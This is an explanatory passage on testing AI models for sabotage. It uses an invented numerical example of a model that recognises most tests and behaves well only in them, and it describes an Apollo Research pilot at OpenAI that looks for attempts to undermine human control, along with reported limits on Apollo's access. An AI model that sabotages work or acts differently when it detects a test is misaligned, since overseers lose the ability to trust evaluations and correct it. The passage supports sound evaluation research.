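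In an example with invented numbers, a model would sabotage 10% of certain tasks in real use, but it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will therefore see sabotage in only 2% of their trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that 100 of them reveal nothing is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). For a model that never recognised a test, the chance would be roughly 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). Running more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because the model may recognise all of them.

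Evaluators can respond by studying what models did when nobody had set up a safety test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine human control, including during ordinary internal use of the models. The team will also check whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. This is the closest AI evaluation comes to a swipe sample, because the team looks for traces of past behaviour instead of asking for a demonstration.

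Voluntary outside access works only if evaluators can see enough of the records. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.
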